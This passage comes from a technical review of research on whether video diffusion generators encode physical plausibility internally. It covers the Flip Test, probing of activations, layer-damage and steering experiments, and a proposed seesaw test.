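The difference between two frames might also be so small that it is lost when a model compresses them into a latent. The closest box pairs differ by 1.6 centimetres. If the box is 200 pixels wide in the picture, that difference is 16 pixels, or two cells of a latent that shrinks each side by a factor of eight. It might be even smaller if the model first reduced the size of the picture.

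Lost detail does not seem to be the main problem, because the models also failed when the difference was large. No model solved any of the 15 box pairs, even though the widest pairs differ by 9 centimetres, nearly half the width of the box. The sweep curves also stayed flat to their ends, whereas Gemini 4 Argon, answering directly, was right more than 90 percent of the time once a frame was eleven steps from the tipping point. Compression may well add errors in the closest cases, and running the measuring agent on frames passed through a model's autoencoder would show how many.

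The wording of the prompt is harder to rule out as a cause. The prompt for the simulated box includes the fact that the outcome depends on the overhang, which should help. But it also mentions falling to the floor, which a generator might treat as a request to show a fall. Similarly, in *Motion Without State*, naming a tray led generators to show balls going into it. In one pair with a book at the edge of a desk, seven of the 11 models showed the book falling in both clips.

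This can't be the whole explanation, because the models didn't always generate the more eventful outcome. In a pair where a ball either rolls through a narrow gap or gets stuck, six models showed it rolling through both times and three showed it stuck both times. In tests from *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), nine video models were given the starting state with no description of the event, and they still made physical errors, such as returning a ball on a seesaw to a place it had already left. But errors within a single clip don't show whether the paired clips in the Flip Test would have differed more without the prompt. Repeating the test with a prompt that mentions neither outcome would show that.

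Luo and colleagues suggest another, still untested, change to the input. Before the model generates a clip, they would give it two examples from a different scene, such as a ball that just fits through an opening and a slightly larger one that doesn't. The examples would indicate which difference matters without giving away the answer. If the examples raised the scores with no further training, the models must already have been able to detect that difference in the picture.

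## Signals of physical plausibility inside video generators

The Flip Test compares finished clips, so it can't show whether a generator represents the overhang of a box but fails to use it. To test that, researchers have to read the network's activations, as Chen and colleagues did for depth in Stable Diffusion. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026), Esmati, Nath and colleagues read the activations of three video generators and concluded that the networks encode more about physics than their clips show.

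### Running a film backwards

A plausibility probe needs films already labelled as possible or impossible, but a generator normally starts from random noise and makes its own. Esmati and colleagues therefore took films from IntPhys and InfLevel and ran them backwards through each generator, starting from each film's latent. Every reverse step subtracts the movement toward a clean clip that the network predicts:

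z(t − h) = z(t) − h·v(z(t), t)

Here z(t) is the latent at stage t, v is the predicted direction, and h is the step size. An exact reversal would use the direction at the earlier point, which isn't available yet, so every step adds a small error. After 100 steps the latent is close to noise, and generating from that noise reproduces the original video with minor flaws.

The researchers recorded the activations of every layer and averaged them over each clip. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on 60 percent of the clips to tell possible from impossible ones and tested it on the rest.

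Probes on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 were right 81.3 percent of the time when the input was halfway between film and noise, averaged over the model's layers and both sets of films. Probes on V-JEPA 2 (ViT-L) scored 71.4 percent. The generators CogVideoX and LTX-Video also beat V-JEPA 2. Probes on the latents alone scored 50 percent, the same as guessing, and Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generators construct the signal themselves while removing noise.

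The lead over V-JEPA 2 may be partly due to averaging over layers. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that probes can barely detect plausibility in the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers, but their accuracy then jumps to 85 to 95 percent on IntPhys. A network that scored 50 percent in a third of its layers and 85 percent in the others would average 73 percent. Wan2.1's best layer reached 88.9 percent, so the best layers of the two networks may be about equally good.

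On the harder IntPhys 2, every network scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent, and the generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. LTX-Video scored highest of the three generators on IntPhys 2, although it had the lowest peak accuracy on the original IntPhys films. This weakens a suggestion by Esmati and colleagues that narrower networks, such as the small Wan2.1, have a clearer physical signal because they have less capacity to represent texture.

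### Was the information missing from the latents?

The score of 50 percent for the latents is weaker evidence than it seems, because the possible and impossible films in a simple IntPhys set combine the same beginnings and endings, which defeats a linear probe. If the autoencoder compresses the beginning and the ending more or less separately, a linear probe just adds a score for each:

| Film | Probe's score |
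|---|---|
| Possible | b₁ + e₁ |
| Possible | b₂ + e₂ |
| Impossible | b₁ + e₂ |
| Impossible | b₂ + e₁ |

Whatever the four numbers are, a possible film outscores an impossible one in exactly two of the four comparisons, unless there are ties. A probe can do better only if something has already combined the beginning and the ending in a way that addition can't reproduce.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) showed that simple measurements of change between frames help a linear probe pick the physically possible film from a pair. Ghorbani compressed the 360 labelled IntPhys films into latents with Wan2.1's autoencoder, divided each frame into a 4 by 4 grid and measured how much each part changed from one frame to the next, ignoring the direction of the change. A linear probe given these measurements and the grid itself picked the possible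 film in 80 percent of pairs and correctly classified 62 percent of films judged individually. No linear probe given only the latents picked correctly in more than 55 percent of pairs.

The latents therefore contain information about plausibility. The network calculates its activations from the latent and the prompt, so it can't add information about the film that neither contains. It can make the information easier to read, and Wan2.1's transformer probably does, since 81 percent on single films is well above 62, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the 81 percent also includes InfLevel. Running the same probes on a transformer with random weights would be a useful control, because it also combines frames and might make some of the difference readable without any training.

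### Speed, direction and gravity

A probe that detects physically impossible videos might be detecting little more than a sudden change in part of the picture. That shortcut is less likely to work for a probe that recovers a physical quantity. Esmati and colleagues used simulated clips of a ball flying in an arc, taken from Kang and colleagues' study. They recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from the generators' activations, with an R² of at least 0.99 for all three generators. For its starting speed, R² was 0.88 for Wan2.1 and about 0.99 for the other two.

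The finished film shows the ball's whole path, so some of this may also be easy to read from the input. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) measured how much can be read that way. They simulated 200 clips each of rolling balls, colliding balls and balls in flight, and tested larger generators, including the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. They mixed each clip with random noise, ran the network once, and trained linear probes on the activations around the ball and on the same part of the input.

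For the speed of a rolling ball, the activations lost most of their advantage as the noise was reduced, because a probe could then read the speed from the latent too. Even without noise, though, the latent for one short group of frames gave an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12 for the strength of gravity, while the activations at the same point, with noise added, gave 0.41 to 0.81. Gravity shows up only as a change in speed, so the network must have combined information from across the clip and stored the result near the ball.

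The method could inflate these scores, because the probe reads a small disk that follows the ball's true position, and the disk's path may itself reveal how the ball moves. When Kneifl and colleagues moved the disk along a mirror image of the path, away from the ball, the probe could still partly recover direction, but it did clearly better on the ball itself. The probes for Wan2.1 and CogVideoX also worked on new scenes, such as one with a can instead of a ball, after the researchers corrected their scale using ten clips. The probes for a third generator, Open-Sora 2.0, mostly did not.

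When Esmati and colleagues converted films back into noise in 20 steps instead of 100, Wan2.1's probe accuracy fell from 82 to 57 percent, though the noise could still be turned back into a recognisable film. They concluded that the physical signal belongs to the exact path the network would follow with infinitely small steps. A more accurate method of taking the 20 steps recovered part of the loss, which supports their conclusion. But Kneifl and colleagues added noise in a single step, without following any such path, and could still read speed and direction very well. Perhaps errors from large steps obscure the small differences between matched films, while a ball's speed is easier to detect.

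### How much depends on the probe

The type of probe also affects whether generators seem better or worse than other video networks. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared LTX-Video with several versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE. It used linear probes on averaged activations, as well as an attentive probe, a small transformer that can compare different moments of the clip.

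On IntPhys 2, a set of four videos counted as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six. The evaluation also used pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, mostly from InfLevel and GRASP, and required both answers to be right.

| Network | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Video pairs, linear | Video pairs, attentive |
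|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25% | 25% |

The generator matched or beat the other two networks with linear probes but fell behind both with attentive probes. Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes, so their comparison favours networks that encode the information in a simple form and doesn't show that generators hold more of it. The IntPhys 2 scores come from only 51 sets of films, and the attentive probe does some of the frame comparison itself. Still, the 83 percent score on the video pairs shows that LTX-Video's activations contain a usable signal of physical plausibility.

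The signal is much weaker for the errors that generators actually make. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) used clips from seven generators, with human ratings of physical common sense from *VideoPhy*. They added noise to each clip, passed it through CogVideoX and trained linear probes on the model's layers to predict the rating. The probe on the best layer had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.64, depending on the noise level. At the heaviest noise they tested, a probe on the latent had an AUC of about 0.54.

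A probe could classify some clips correctly by recognising which generator made them, so Tang and colleagues also trained and tested probes on one generator's clips at a time, which gave an average AUC of 0.61. When they tested probes on clips from a different generator, the average fell to 0.54, close to chance. A probe that detected broken physics in general should have transferred better, so these probes probably rely largely on how each generator's mistakes tend to look.

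Joseph and colleagues found that, in V-JEPA 2, the features that reveal whether a video is physically possible barely overlap with those that encode the direction of motion, although both become readable at the same depth. They argue that the network lacks the compact, reusable variables of a physics engine, such as a single velocity used for every task. This would fit a network that detects violations without simulating the scene, but the limited overlap doesn't fully establish that, since a network could calculate plausibility from velocity in earlier steps and store the answer separately. The study didn't cover diffusion models, which may be organised differently.

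### Is the signal already visible in the generator's own estimate?

Latents aren't the only baseline worth testing. At every step of generation, a diffusion model's output implies an estimate of the finished clip. In Wan2.1, where the network predicts the direction v from noise to clip, the estimate from the noisy latent xₜ is

x̂₁ = xₜ + (1 − t)·v

The network calculates v from its activations. If a probe on the activations predicts physical plausibility better than a simple measurement of the estimate does, the activations might contain information that the estimate lacks, or the measurement might just be poor.

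Ghorbani set out to show that generators have hidden physical knowledge, but mostly found the opposite. He studied three versions of text-to-motion models, which turn a sentence into a moving human figure. They output joint positions, so he could calculate the physics of every estimate directly. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on the best layer of one model predicted the balance of the final motion with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a linear probe on the estimate.

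That advantage disappeared when he allowed nonlinear probes and tuned them equally carefully for both. The table shows scores for the same model at the same stage of generation, as R² except where marked.

| Property of the final motion | From the estimate | From one layer | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Feet off the ground (AUC) | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| How fast a jumping body falls | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

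For balance and whether the feet are off the ground, adding a layer improved the score by at most 0.01 in any of the three models. It helped more with the downward acceleration of a jump, raising the score by about 0.08. That gain shrank to about 0.04 at 40 percent of the way through and to less than 0.02 by 60 percent, as the estimate improved. In the third model, the gain was small and unreliable.

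In these models, then, little of the apparent hidden knowledge remains under the stricter comparison, and what remains is brief. Video generators may be different, because a program can't read acceleration from a blurry estimate of a video as directly as from a list of joints. Ghorbani proposes running the same test on them, using the fall rate of an object that software can track in the finished clip. Until someone does, the video studies show that generators encode physical information, but not that they encode more than can be read from their own estimates.

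### Changing the activations

None of these probes shows whether a generator uses the information. To investigate this, Esmati and colleagues damaged one layer at a time. They regenerated a physically possible film from its recovered noise, adding random noise to the chosen layer's activations at every step. They then ran the new clip backwards and used the plausibility probe to measure how much less possible it looked.

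In Wan2.1, damaging the early layers had the largest effect, peaking around layers 3 to 5, although probes detected plausibility best at layer 22 of 30. CogVideoX was also most sensitive to damage in its first few layers, and LTX-Video in its early and late layers. A layer where a probe works well therefore doesn't necessarily have the most influence on the output. The network may compute the relevant features early and then just pass them through the later layers.

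The experiment doesn't show that the generator uses a plausibility signal in its early layers. Every later layer depends on them, so damaging them could degrade the whole video, including its physics. The measure can't separate these effects, because the probe might also rate a badly distorted but physically possible clip as impossible. A more specific test would remove only the pattern the probe reads, compare the result with that of removing a random pattern of the same size, and measure the motion in the new clips directly.

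Kneifl and colleagues came closer to this by steering a rolling ball. They chose random seeds for which the ball rolled left and, during the noisiest part of generation, pushed the activations toward the pattern that their probe associated with rolling right. In all three generators, this reversed the ball more often than a prompt saying that it rolls right. The prompt reversed the ball for 30 percent of seeds in Wan2.1 and at most 4 percent in the other two. Pushing the activations toward the leftward pattern never reversed it.

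The generators therefore use something in these activations to set the ball's direction, but it may not be a velocity. The pattern has a separate set of numbers for every position in the clip, so it could instead represent a ball that appears further to the right in each frame, much as Chen and colleagues moved an object in Stable Diffusion by shifting its outline. The researchers could not steer any other quantity, including speed and gravity, so it is still unknown whether the generators use those.

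Steering is easier to demonstrate in networks that don't generate video, but it is less informative. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, shifted VideoMAE's activations along the direction that a plausibility probe reads, and the same probe's classification changed. That change was almost certain to happen, and it doesn't show whether the network uses that direction for its own predictions.

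Tang and colleagues trained a small network, called a verifier, to predict people's physics ratings from a generator's activations, and used it to choose among four unfinished clips. With the verifier, the smaller CogVideoX model scored 0.515 out of 1 on PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts about physical laws. Choosing at random among the four clips gave 0.490, so the verifier added about 0.025. The published score for a single clip was 0.370. A random choice should be no better on average than a single clip, so the gap between 0.370 and 0.490 probably comes from some other difference in the setup.

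They also used the verifier to push the unfinished clip toward a higher rating:

ε̃ = ε̂ − w·σₜ·∇ log r(zₜ)

Here ε̂ is the noise the generator predicts, r the verifier's rating of the unfinished clip zₜ, σₜ the noise level and w the strength of the push. The symbol ∇ stands for the change to the clip that would raise the rating fastest. Choosing among clips had made almost no difference for the larger CogVideoX model, but adding this push raised its score from 0.363 to 0.496. On 42 of the 66 Physics-IQ scenes, a version of the same model improved from 24.2 to 26.2 out of 100. The push did not further improve the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1.

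The gain for CogVideoX shows that its activations contain enough information for a trained verifier to improve its clips. But the verifier learned to judge physical plausibility from human ratings, so the result doesn't show that CogVideoX had its own standard of plausibility. The result also calls for some caution because PhyGenBench relies on automatic judges, including GPT-4o, and the gain on Physics-IQ was much smaller.

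### Why the same generators can fail the Flip Test

These results need not conflict with the Flip Test, where generators solved very few of the simulated pairs, because the two kinds of test give the network very different information. When Esmati and colleagues run a film backwards through the generator, the input contains the whole event, including the moment when an object vanishes. The noise at the end still encodes the film, since the generator can recover it from there. In the Flip Test, the generator receives only one frame, from before anything has happened.

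In the collision clips, Kneifl and colleagues found that the activations for frames before the impact already contained information about the balls' speeds after it. For Wan2.1, the probe's score on these frames was 80 percent of its score on the later frames. But the network processes all the frames together, and the input included the collision and its result, so the network could have passed the later speeds back to the earlier frames without predicting them.

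Recognising a violation can also take less information than generating an outcome. The amount of change in each part of the frame is enough to pick the physically possible film in most IntPhys pairs, but not to predict whether a box will fall. A network could therefore pick the right film without being able to predict the fall.

The other explanation is that the generator computes the outcome but doesn't use it, as the taxi model sometimes failed to use its own map. There are hints of this. If a generator made full use of its plausibility signal, its denoising error should be higher on impossible clips. Tang and colleagues tested this on human-rated clips. For the two CogVideoX models, the denoising error predicted the ratings with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.49, compared with 0.68 and 0.66 for the trained verifiers. For Wan2.1 the gap was much smaller, with 0.63 for the denoising error and 0.66 for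 the verifier. Some of the gap is expected for all three models, because only the verifiers were trained on ratings. The study of the bouncing basketball also found that adjusting Wan2.1's attention without retraining it improved its physics, but that doesn't show that the model had computed the right outcome in the clips it got wrong.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to probe the generator while it makes a clip, given only a single frame. The frame might show a seesaw with a block on each side, both made of the same material. The seesaw tips toward the side where weight times distance from the pivot is greater. Researchers could use linear probes to test for the blocks' sizes, their distances from the pivot and the correct outcome during the first few generation steps, before the motion has taken shape.

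If the probes can't find the sizes and distances, the generator has probably not extracted them from the picture. If they find these but not the outcome, it has probably not computed what happens. If they find the correct outcome in clips where the seesaw tips the wrong way, the generator has computed the outcome but doesn't use it. A seesaw suits this test better than the overhanging box, because a linear probe could get the box's outcome by subtracting widths and overhangs encoded in the network, even if the network hadn't computed the outcome itself. Multiplying weight by distance is harder for a linear probe.

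The researchers would also need to read the generator's estimate with equal care, because the answer may already be visible there. They could then change the encoded distance of one block, without changing the picture or the prompt, and see whether the seesaw tips the other way. If it tips the other way only when the change crosses the balance point, and a random change of the same size doesn't have this effect, the generator is using the distance to determine what happens.
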